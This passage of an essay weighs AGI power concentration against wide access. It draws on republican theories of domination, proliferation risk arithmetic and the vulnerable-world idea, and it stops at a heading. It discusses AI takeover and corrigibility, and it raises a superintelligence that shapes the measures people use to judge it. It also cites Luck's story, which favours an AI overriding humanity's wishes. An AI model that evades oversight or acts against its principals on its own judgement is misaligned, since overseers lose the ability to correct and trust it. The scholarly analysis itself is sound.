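A single ruler could meet this criterion. Bostrom and colleagues write that magnanimity could come from many actors with different values, each with some influence, or from one extremely powerful and generous actor. The first arrangement looks safer if the actors' characters are independent, any one of them could pay for everybody, and the others would not interfere. Suppose each potential controller has a 10 per cent chance of caring nothing for other people. The chance that nobody shares is then 10 per cent with a single controller and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, with three. But three rivals might spend their fortunes on weapons against one another and have nothing left to share.

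The case for continuity counts more directly against concentration. Bostrom and colleagues expect that AI could shift income from workers to owners of capital, give the first developer a decisive strategic advantage, and let regimes survive without public support. Nobody knows who would gain, so cautious people have reason to agree on insurance in advance. The same reasoning applies to power, since most people would rather have guaranteed control over their own life than a 10 per cent chance of control over ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of no power. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that everyone should keep some guaranteed power or inalienable rights, a condition that the generous ruler's world does not meet.

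Egalitarians may still have doubts about continuity, because it also protects the present distribution. If people swapped places at random, the poor would on average gain at the expense of today's elites. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want to narrow the gap between rich and poor, rather than have a few poor people trade places with the rich.

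### Power that needs justification whatever it is for

Universal benefit and magnanimity concern what people receive. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that good results are not enough to justify power over others. Power over someone is a relation in which one party can significantly affect another's interests, options, beliefs or desires. Lazar distinguishes it from "power to", the ability to get things done, which society can distribute more or less fairly like other goods. For example, AI that gives a poor person competent legal advice increases that person's power to act.

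Such power is more serious the stronger its effects are, the more of a person's life it covers and the more people it reaches. Lazar calls the number of people reached "concentration", which differs from what the Herfindahl index measures. If three equal companies each had power over a billion people, the index would be only 0.33, but each company's power would be highly concentrated in Lazar's sense.

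Three objections apply to power over others even when its holder uses it well. Such power threatens individual freedom, because the holder can interfere with people's choices. It puts people in unequal social relations. And if it is not in some sense an expression of the people's will, it conflicts with their collective self-determination. Lazar writes that great benefits might outweigh these objections, but that they are fully met only when the holder exercises power for the right ends, in the right way and with proper authority.

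Lazar illustrates the requirement of authority with the smartphone apps that traced contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. The apps could work well only with a protocol from Google and Apple, who chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. The companies may have struck the right balance, but the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

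By these standards, the generous ruler has the right ends but lacks fair procedures and authority. The companies in the market may do no better, since Lazar makes the same complaint about the executives who run today's digital platforms. Competition would limit what each company could do to its customers, but it would not give any company the authority to set the terms on which everyone lives. A world democracy with a single AGI could meet all these standards if it gave people reasons for its decisions and ways to contest them.

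Lazar does not say how large a benefit would have to be to outweigh the objections, so a defender of the ruler can still argue that equal wealth for all is worth the loss of standing. Vast wealth weakens that argument. If a twentieth of world output could give everyone a good income, an elected government or a few heavily taxed companies could also pay for it, and people would not need to accept a ruler to get it. The ruler's defenders would then have to name a benefit that the alternatives could not provide, such as protection from a catastrophe.

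## Domination and legitimacy under a benevolent controller

Suppose that the generous ruler, who shares the proceeds of the only AGI equally, also prevents catastrophes, censors nobody and imprisons nobody without good reason. Relational egalitarians still object to the ruler's superior position, and republicans add that the ruler's subjects are not free. (Republicanism in this sense is a tradition of political philosophy that goes back to ancient Rome and has nothing to do with the American party.)

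### The kind master

Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) presents the best-known modern version of this tradition. On his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at its own discretion, even if it never does.

The standard example is a slave whose kind master could whip him but lets him do as he likes. Pettit explains why this slave is unfree by comparing his own theory with two others. Thomas Hobbes held that an obstacle takes away people's freedom only if it stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that, on this view, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Berlin compared options to doors and required all of them to be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit also requires that no doorkeeper be able to shut them. The kind master is such a doorkeeper,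 because the slave does as he wishes only with the master's permission.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two further cases. A slave who studies his master's moods may learn to avoid the whip, which makes him safer but no freer. A colony that its empire neglects may face less interference than it will from its own government after independence, yet few people would say that independence had made it less free. A kinder master would improve the slave's life, but on the republican view the slave would be freer only if the master had less power over him or he depended less on the master.

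Pettit also counts husbands and employers as dominating others if they have such powers by law but never use them, and may even wish they did not have them. A controller of AGI could be in the same position. Someone who gained control by accident and hated having it would dominate people as much as a willing tyrant, but it would be strange to blame that person. The controller would deserve blame if they could safely give up or limit their power and chose not to.

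Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference arising from an imbalance of power. People with unequal wealth can pass this test, but the generous ruler's subjects fail it despite their equal wealth, because anyone sensible would try to stay in the ruler's favour.

Some critics think that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. If they are right, a benevolent ruler's subjects could be freer than the citizens of any democracy. Suppose that in a given year the ruler has a one-in-a-billion chance of wronging any given person, while a democracy wrongs one citizen in a thousand. Someone who cares only about interference should choose the ruler. A republican thinks the subjects have lost something that these odds do not measure, because their safety depends on another person's will. Evidence cannot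 settle that disagreement. It is also hard to see how anyone could establish odds of one in a billion for a person whom nobody can stop.

### Sparrow's argument and Luck's reply

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that superintelligent machines might, if we were lucky, keep us as pets. In 2023 Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argued that this would be a bad outcome however kind the machines were. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument in steps, which come to this:

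1. We should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free who lives under domination.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
4. We should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow takes the link between freedom and domination from Pettit, and argues that friendliness does not prevent domination, because a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator. Nor would it be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted and listen to the answers. Governments should do that too, but citizens also need a way to stop a government that has failed to convince them. Their last resort is to overthrow it, which they could not do to a superintelligence. Sparrow also doubts that engineers could build a superintelligence incapable of wanting to harm people, or that a machine with such fixed limits on its desires would count as an agent.

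Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. God, as some philosophers conceive of him, is perfectly good, but also all-powerful and impossible to remove. If Sparrow's reasoning is sound, God dominates humanity and people should hope that he does not exist. Luck finds no difference between God and a friendly superintelligence that would avoid this conclusion. Luck therefore grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but rejects the premise that we should want unlimited freedom. Luck argues that we should want "optimal" freedom, which leaves room for an agent that interferes only when interfering is right.

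Luck's main example is a story with two endings. A friendly AI makes humanity rich, luxury corrupts people, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In the first ending, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attack. Most people would share Luck's preference for the second ending, in which the AI dominates humanity.

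The story shows that other things can matter more than freedom from domination, so Sparrow's argument fails as a proof. But the story does not show that people should accept a master, because an AI that could block attacks on other civilisations and do nothing else would have prevented the massacre just as well. A republican could even welcome that AI on grounds of non-domination, since the aliens have as much reason as anyone not to live at another species' mercy.

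Luck also points out that parents dominate their children and should do so, but concedes that adults are not vulnerable as children are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a relationship can be valuable overall without being valuable in every part. For example, children's rights reduced the power of parents, and that was a gain.

The parallel with God has a different weakness, since people decide whether to build a superintelligence but not whether God exists. Someone might accept a master who already existed and still refuse to create one. The account Luck uses also defines God as good, whereas engineers would have to find out whether their AI was friendly. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

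Sparrow's argument is a serious but inconclusive reason against a friendly superintelligence. It is stronger against a human ruler, because Luck's defence requires an agent that interferes only for the right reasons. Hardly anyone would claim this of a human being, and lasting power may also corrupt a person's character.

### Machines and the people who command them

Sparrow assumes that an AI can be a master, but on Pettit's theory only agents can dominate, because domination is subjection to somebody's will. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) conclude that replacing officials with machines can make people freer. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" can act on a dislike, but an automated system that applies fixed rules has no dislikes to act on, and nobody needs to flatter it. This holds only if the people's representatives introduce the system,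 citizens can contest its decisions, and it weighs only factors that everyone can accept. A bank's lending algorithm that meets none of these conditions carries out the bankers' will.

By the same reasoning, an AGI with perfect intent alignment is an instrument and its controller is the master. If it answered to a democratic legislature instead, it could be a better public servant than any human official. Sparks and Jayaram still see a loss in that case, because people can blame an official and expect the official to feel it, but they cannot sensibly resent a machine. Its designers can also plead that they did not foresee what it would do.

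Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for highly advanced AI that has something equivalent to a will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a test for recognising such a system, which is whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control its actions. A superintelligence that made and revised long-term plans would probably qualify. It would dominate everyone if it governed on its own judgement, but if it reliably obeyed a controller, the controller would dominate everyone else. If it obeyed but could stop whenever it chose, it would dominate the controller too.

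Other philosophers think that domination does not require a will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of warehouses where an algorithm assigns work and can cut slow workers' hours or dismiss them, usually with no way to appeal. Republicans like Pettit would answer that the company dominates the workers through the algorithm. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, wants people to be able to hold both algorithms and their developers to account, and warns that national governments struggle to do this with multinational companies. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that even AI systems that seem innocent can dominate citizens, because people's basic liberties increasingly depend on them. Whether the algorithm or the company dominates the workers, a dismissed worker needs someone who can hear an appeal and reverse the decision.

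### Rulers far more capable than the ruled

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Tony Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government all assume that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly similar ability. Political theorists never had to state this assumption because it has always been true. To see what happens without it, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a narrow constitutional mandate, such as monitoring threats to human survival. The superintelligence sincerely tries to do its job. Human institutions have the legal right to suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost judges it by six requirements.

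| Requirement | What it demands | Existing or past case | Prospects under a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Authority that citizens have reason to accept | Software that scores defendants' risk for sentencing courts | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Open reasoning, a duty to answer for decisions, and sanctions | Central banks | Fails for now; technical progress might help |
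| Corrigibility | People can correct the ruler or shut it down | Roman dictators | Unsolved; technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | People can contest and constrain the ruler | European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Power stays at the lowest level that can do the job | National parliaments' right to object to EU laws | Fails; better institutions might help |
| Resilience | One failure does not bring down the rest | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better institutions might help |

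Under human rulers, one safeguard can make up for another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its head, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. People would lose these safeguards together under a superintelligence, because all of them depend on people's ability to judge the ruler's performance. Better tools might reveal hidden reasoning, but Rost argues that they would not help if no human could follow the reasoning even with full access to it.

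This undermines the main republican protection against the state, which is the power to contest its decisions. To contest a decision, a citizen has to notice that it harms her, understand it well enough to object, and find a court that can judge the objection and enforce its ruling. *Slaves to the algorithms?* (Sparrow, 2026) similarly argues that citizens often cannot contest the decisions of governments that already use AI, because the reasons are inscrutable. Under Rost's superintelligence, the constitution could still grant a right of appeal that is useless in practice.

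People may not need to understand as much as Rost supposes. Residents of a town can tell that their water is clean without understanding the design of the treatment plant, and people could judge an AI by its results in the same way. Rost objects that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. That is most worrying where results are hard to observe, as with protection from catastrophe, the benefit most likely to justify a single ruler. If twenty years pass without the release of an engineered plague, people may be unable to tell whether the ruler prevented five plagues or none.

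Citizens could understand a human controller's motives, because the controller has an ordinary mind, but they might not understand the plans made by the controller's AGI. AI advisers of their own would narrow this gap if they did not come from the controller, which is a reason to have more than one AGI. Rost examines only a single superintelligence, but expects that several with different goals, checking one another, might ease the problems of resilience and non-domination.

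### Supremacy without permission

Even a controller who rules well may have wronged people by the way they came to power. Owen Cotton-Barratt compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels that could give its owner power over the world (*AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, 2024). He suggests that gaining enough power to take over the world, whatever the aim, might be evil by the standards of common-sense morality. All other countries, organisations and people lose power, perhaps abruptly, even if many of them are later glad of the result. Winning people over to one's values is legitimate, as is growing rich by selling them goods and services.

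Cotton-Barratt, who wrote a deliberately one-sided essay, conceded that illegitimacy may not be reason enough to hold back. On the essay's LessWrong forum page, *ai centralization and the one ring*, one reader objected that centralisation itself is not the problem. The reader argued that it matters whether good or evil processes hold power, and that a decentralised race would also be very bad. This objection bears on the overall choice but does not refute the charge of illegitimacy, which, as Cotton-Barratt explained in the same discussion, rests on reasons that apply almost regardless of the consequences.

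The contrast with commerce is harder to defend. Suppose a company becomes supreme by selling AI services that billions of people freely buy. If supremacy requires the agreement of the people it disempowers, honest sales do not provide it, because customers agreed only to their purchases. Growing slowly would at least give those people time to object.

Superior ability does not make a controller's rule legitimate either. A controller might claim the right to rule because the AGI makes better decisions than any government. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, calls this reasoning the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but still has to ask permission before performing it.

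How much consent could achieve depends on its terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Pettit in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only at a day's notice. Bob does not dominate her, since he has to answer to her for how he uses the keys. If a world referendum gave a controller permanent power, however, the voters would have chosen a master they could no longer dismiss, and people born later would have had no vote. An annual vote on renewal would bring the arrangement closer to Andrea's, as long as the controller could not ignore a defeat.

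In an extreme emergency, Roman law allowed the Senate to appoint a dictator for up to six months, to preserve the constitution but not to change it. The classic example is Cincinnatus, who took office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the success of this system to limits on the dictator's advantage over other Romans, to a society that expected him to step down, and to the consequences he would have faced for refusing. The controller of an AGI might escape all these pressures. A legal mandate would still distinguish such a controller from a usurper, but only if it was granted before the controller gained supremacy, while parliament could still refuse.

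Cotton-Barratt thinks a large international coalition would be better than one company or country, though still somewhat illegitimate without the support of citizens and ideally their oversight. That support would be hard to win if AI advanced quickly and might be easier if it advanced slowly. If countries with five billion people built an AGI together under fair rules, the other three billion would still face a single organised power in which they had no vote.

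### Many owners or one constitution

The history of slavery suggests that if one master of AGI is objectionable, many owners would be no better. A slave society could have thousands of masters, none of whom ruled the country, and its slaves were no freer as a result. Republican theorists therefore treat domination by private parties as a separate problem from domination by the state.

Suppose only five companies own AGIs. Well-ordered markets may reduce domination, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they may do little for people who depend on the owners for their basic needs. Nineteenth-century American labour republicans complained of such dependence under industrial capitalism. A few people owned the land and tools, so workers could leave a particular boss but still had to work for one. People without an AGI might depend on the five companies in the same way. If AGIs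 were also effective weapons, each owner might be able to coerce non-owners directly, and people would have to placate five masters instead of one, unless the owners restrained one another.

The five companies might also act together. If the mere possibility of joint action counted as domination, everybody would always be dominated, because some group could always stop any given person from doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the republican theorist Frank Lovett answers this problem by counting only groups that have solved their coordination problems or are about to. Rich diners in a restaurant who can expect one another's support in having a homeless man thrown out are such a group, but a class of students who could in theory drive out their professor usually is not. Five chief executives who know one another well are more like the diners, while millions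 of separate owners would be more like the students.

But a single authority does not have to be a master. Pettit wants a state strong enough to protect people from private power, which raises the question of who will protect them from the state. The republican answer is that citizens should share control of the state equally. Officials must give reasons in public, everyone must be able to challenge their decisions, and impartial bodies must hear the challenges. A democracy with the only AGI could write all this into its constitution. But if the AGI did the work of soldiers and officials, the constitution would bind the government only if the AGI would refuse an unlawful order, or if it needed the agreement of several people who would refuse.

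*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, opposes any monopoly on intelligence, even one held by a benevolent AI. It argues that the United States has survived for 250 years because of checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been saints or geniuses. It also warns that centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future, which counts against any plan for a good ruler to take control first and share power later. The American example supports dividing power better than it supports having many owners of AI, because Congress, the courts and the president check one another within a single state.

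Republicans thus have no fixed preference between one AGI and many. They would choose whichever arrangement lets citizens contest and take back control, even if that means a single AGI rather than five whose owners answer to nobody. Giving everyone an AGI would remove the division between owners and non-owners, but people would still need laws that bind everyone. Without them, even equals are subject to the whim of whoever is stronger at the moment, and if a single AGI could do enough damage, everyone would depend on the goodwill of millions of strangers.

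## Equal access and the danger of proliferation

Whether people should rely on strangers in this way depends on what AGI would enable each stranger to do. An egalitarian would want everyone to have AGI if it mainly helped people to learn, earn a living and protect themselves. But if it also enabled any user to start a pandemic, each person's access would put everyone else at risk. People who fear proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to many independent actors, often conclude that only a few should control AGI.

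### The case for wide access

AGI would be useful for almost everything, so people without it would fall behind in almost everything. It would also be easy to share. Unlike a field, one model can serve a billion people, who compete only for the computing power to run it. Developers' right to keep it for themselves is also doubtful. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 letter from Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg observes that all AI models derive from human knowledge. He uses this to defend distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, but it also supports the wider conclusion that all humanity has some claim to use a model built from its writings.

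Access could also correct existing inequalities of knowledge. Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that cheap and fairly equal access to knowledge helps laypeople deal with experts, consumers with firms, and citizens with politicians. A voter could ask an AI agent whether a minister's claim fits the evidence and what the minister said about it two years ago. Few people check such claims today because doing so takes time and expertise. Politicians who expected every listener to check might also make fewer dubious claims.

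Page cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to look into political questions became more accurate and better at telling true information from false. Ordinary internet searches produced about the same gains, so the experiment is evidence that AI informs people, but not that it does so better than older tools. Page's other example is *Operação Serenata de Amor*, a Brazilian project from 2016 whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. Rosie shows that AI can help citizens watch officials. Because one group of activists with the right software can do this for a whole country, it requires that independent groups have access to AI, but not that everyone does.

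The third benefit is self-defence. Zuckerberg imagines a world in which only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and can win in court even when in the wrong. Zuckerberg argues that if everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better representation. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

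The trade publication PPC Land pointed out that these examples compare one owner with universal ownership and skip the case in between, where everyone has access but some have far more than others. Suppose a tenant's free account includes an hour of legal reasoning and the landlord buys ten thousand hours. Both have a superintelligent lawyer, but the landlord may keep much of the old advantage, because a lawyer's value depends on how good the other side's lawyer is. Meta plans to offer free versions and to auction extra computing power, and an auction favours people who can pay more. Access to the same model would therefore equalise people much less in contests such as lawsuits than in activities like learning a language, where other people's computing power doesn't make one's own less useful.

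Page adds the condition that AI must serve each user's interests, and that competition and transparency must limit the companies' influence over what it tells people. If a billion citizens used the same model to check their politicians, its developer could slant all their answers at once.

### What OpenAI and Meta have proposed

The leaders of both companies have promised to spread superintelligence, though on different conditions. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that developers should first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Altman expected society to make plenty of mistakes with it and to adapt quickly, which is a reasonable expectation if people survive those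 mistakes.

Zuckerberg at first became more cautious. In 2024 he had called open-source AI necessary for a positive future, partly because it would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them pursue their own goals, but warned that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

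In his bolder letter of August 2026, Zuckerberg rejects the idea of a single benevolent superintelligence because people's values conflict and no system could serve them all. He thinks an agent should instead share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. In his view, the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta also returned to open weights. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), it opened its Muse Glimmer model and promised an open version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and these are the largest American open models.

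In the letter, Zuckerberg admits that history offers few precedents for judging the biological and chemical risks, and says he would change strategy if harmful cases began to appear. That policy works only if the first cases are small. He also acknowledges that an AI able to improve itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else while using a fraction of the world's computing power. Giving everybody an agent would not prevent this. In response to this risk, he proposes that companies devote a large majority of their computing power to people's own goals.

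OpenAI has moved towards caution. In his principles of April 2026, Altman wrote that extremely capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and that society would need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports Altman's addition that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. Under this plan, everyone could still have access, but to a weaker system than developers could build.

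Neither company offers to share control of its most important decisions equally. The Decoder points out that Altman's principles contrast a few powerful companies with empowered users rather than with many competing providers, which allows OpenAI to remain at the centre. Meta gives away some weights and has given its board power over the safety criteria for releases, but Zuckerberg still controls the company. Both men also have commercial reasons for their views. OpenAI sells access, and Meta has less to lose from giving models away because, as Fortune (2026) notes, it has struggled to keep up with rivals that keep theirs closed. These motives don't make their arguments wrong, but their promises are poor evidence that wide access is safe.

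### The arithmetic of many holders

The case against wide access starts from a simple calculation. Suppose n people or organisations hold an AGI, and each has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe with it. Any one of them avoids a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the holders are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

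P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per holder | 1 holder | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A level of trustworthiness that seems excellent in one holder of advanced AI is far too low when there are many, because each holder adds to the total risk of misuse. To keep that risk below 1 per cent with a billion holders, each holder's chance of misusing it could be no more than about one in 100 billion, and no test of character or skill could establish that.

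The same formula applies over time. A single holder with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 63 per cent chance of causing one within a century. Limiting AGI to a few holders therefore lowers the total risk, but the risk remains large unless each holder's annual chance of causing a catastrophe is well below 1 per cent or they soon stop holding dangerous systems.

### The unilateralist's curse

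People who mean no harm can still cause a catastrophe. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the result at a conference, so the most optimistic member decides the matter despite the others' caution.

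The unilateralist's curse arises when several well-meaning people can each take an irreversible step alone. Releasing a model's weights is a clear case, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Suppose five equally careful developers have similar models, and releasing the weights would do harm, with a value of −1. Each developer estimates the value with an independent random error (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1) and releases the model if the estimate is positive. Each then has a 16 per cent chance of releasing the model by mistake. The chance that at least one developer does so is 58 per cent with five developers and 82 per cent with ten.

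Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement, for example by talking it over or voting. If the five developers followed a majority vote, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58 to 3 per cent. Giving each developer a veto would reduce it to almost nothing, but would also often block beneficial releases. If release were beneficial, with a value of +1, a majority would approve it 97 per cent of the time, but at least one developer would veto it 58 per cent of the time.

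Developers have been too cautious before. Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and now calls that worry misplaced. But a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release, so a group that is unsure should normally wait. This supports making irreversible decisions jointly rather than leaving them to one developer, who would make the mistake 16 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a majority of five.

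### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and it has no way to put a ball back.

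Luck has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, so only states have built them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people worldwide, and no government could have caught them all in time.

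The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

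AGI might be a black ball, or it might let people draw the remaining balls very quickly. An AGI that could do the work of a biology department could help its user find dangerous inventions as well as useful ones. Wide access would then increase both the number of people drawing balls and the number who could use a black one. The hypothesis does not include the claim that AGI will have this effect, and Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. But if it does, open access would lead to disaster even if most people are kind.

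### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that the holders are independent, but they might not be. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a hundred holders' AGIs share a hidden flaw. If they do, each holder has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe; otherwise there is no danger. Each holder's overall chance is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 per cent rather than 63, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the flaw doesn't exist. Copies of one model are likely to share flaws. Human motives for misuse, such as hatred or greed, are probably closer to independent.

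Holders also differ in p. Suppose ninety-nine holders each have a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and one has a 50 per cent chance. The total risk is about 50 per cent, but identifying the dangerous holder and denying them access would reduce it to about 1 per cent. When dangerous people are rare and recognisable, screening reduces risk more than a general restriction does, and it is much easier for an egalitarian to accept. When nobody can recognise them beforehand, the only ways to reduce the risk are to limit what all users can do or to defend against what a few of them will try.

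The risk each holder poses may also depend on how many holders there are. It could rise as holders multiply if they race one another and neglect safety, or fall if they watch and deter one another.

The most important assumption is that additional defenders make no difference. A catastrophe requires both an attempted attack, deliberate or accidental, and a failure of defences. Suppose each of a hundred holders has a 10 per cent chance of making an attempt, and defences fail against one attempt in ten. Then p is 1 per cent and the total risk is 63 per cent. If the other holders' AGIs improved the defences until only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, p would be 0.01 per cent and the total risk 1 per cent, no worse than with a single holder and the original defences. The total risk will not grow if the failure rate of defences falls at least as fast as the number of holders rises.

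That is plausible for software, because one person's repair can protect everyone who installs it. Zuckerberg argues that this has made widely used open-source systems more secure, and mentions that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. Defence is harder in biology. Even if AGI designed a vaccine in a day, people would have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them while the disease spread. Bodies also can't be updated the way software can, and deaths are irreversible. A world may therefore be able to withstand open access to AI that is good at hacking but not to AI that is good at making viruses.

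Even when defence is generally stronger, it has to hold every time. An AGI that can invent new kinds of attack needs only one area in which attackers have the advantage, and it might find one.

### Defence and resilience

Some opponents of restriction reply that society should strengthen its defences. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that protect without giving anybody the power to attack or to rule. Examples are air filters and vaccines against disease, software that its makers can prove secure, and ways of checking information that don't depend on a central authority. In the calculation above, these technologies reduce the failure rate of defences without reducing the number of holders.

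In a follow-up essay in 2025, Buterin admitted that defence might not be ready in time and suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial-scale AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so the bodies could not stop one company and spare another. The scheme requires some central power, but it is narrow, and nobody could use it to get ahead.

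The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that governments can keep AI capabilities from spreading, because many people know how to build models and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. They also argue that a model often lacks the context needed to determine whether its user means harm. An email that persuades people to click on a link may be advertising or fraud, depending on who sends it and where the link leads. Email providers and web browsers have this information, so they are better placed to stop fraud. Finally, they warn that restriction makes society more fragile, because if the world relied on a few closely guarded models, one failing or escaping control would cause harm everywhere.

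Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against harms that society can absorb and learn from. Banks lose money to fraud every day and survive. But if a single successful attack could kill millions of people, society may not get a chance to apply what it learns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to build defences. Their case is weaker if AGI arrives within a few years, and much weaker if it can quickly invent new weapons.

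Some defences control physical things instead of models. Zuckerberg expects dangerous materials to be easier to regulate than the spread of knowledge, and wants governments to concentrate on their production and distribution. A company that makes synthetic DNA, for example, could refuse to send parts of a deadly virus to a stranger. Such controls would leave everyone free to use AGI for other purposes, but they would stop working if AGI helped people make the materials at home.

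### Policing many AGIs

People who favour concentration answer that these defences will not be enough, and that a world with many AGIs would then need to watch its inhabitants. If any holder of an AGI could secretly develop a catastrophic weapon, somebody would have to monitor every holder. As chips and manufacturing became more efficient, dangerous projects would need less space, so inspectors would have to search warehouses, then workshops, then homes. Bostrom described an extreme case in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that sends everything to computers for analysis. He thought this might cost less than 1 per cent of world output, but he also listed the dangers, including its usefulness to a tyrant.

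Until now, the need for human labour has limited surveillance. Page notes that towards the end of the East German regime, its secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or about one for every 60 inhabitants. At that rate, watching the whole world would take more than 130 million people. AI would remove this limit, because a state could assign an AI agent to every citizen to read messages, listen to conversations and report early signs of disloyalty. The state could use the same system to look for both engineered viruses and dissidents.

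Giving everyone AGI to avoid concentrating power may therefore end up concentrating it. The people running the surveillance would need the right to enter any home or data centre and enough force to stop anyone with an AGI. Everyone else's AGIs would be little protection against them, so power would be extremely unequal even though access to AGI was equal.

The rejoinder is serious, but its force depends on how small a dangerous project could be. If building or running a catastrophic AGI takes a large data centre, inspectors can monitor a few hundred sites without intruding on private life, much as nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants. If it takes only a single computer, the choice is between surveillance of private life and accepting the risk of catastrophe. Restricting access does not necessarily avoid this choice, because keeping AGI from spreading also means stopping people from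 building their own, which would require the same surveillance if a single computer were enough. Several bodies could share the task, each seeing only part of the information, but no country has shown that this can work on the necessary scale.

### Open models, cyberattacks and Claude Fable 5

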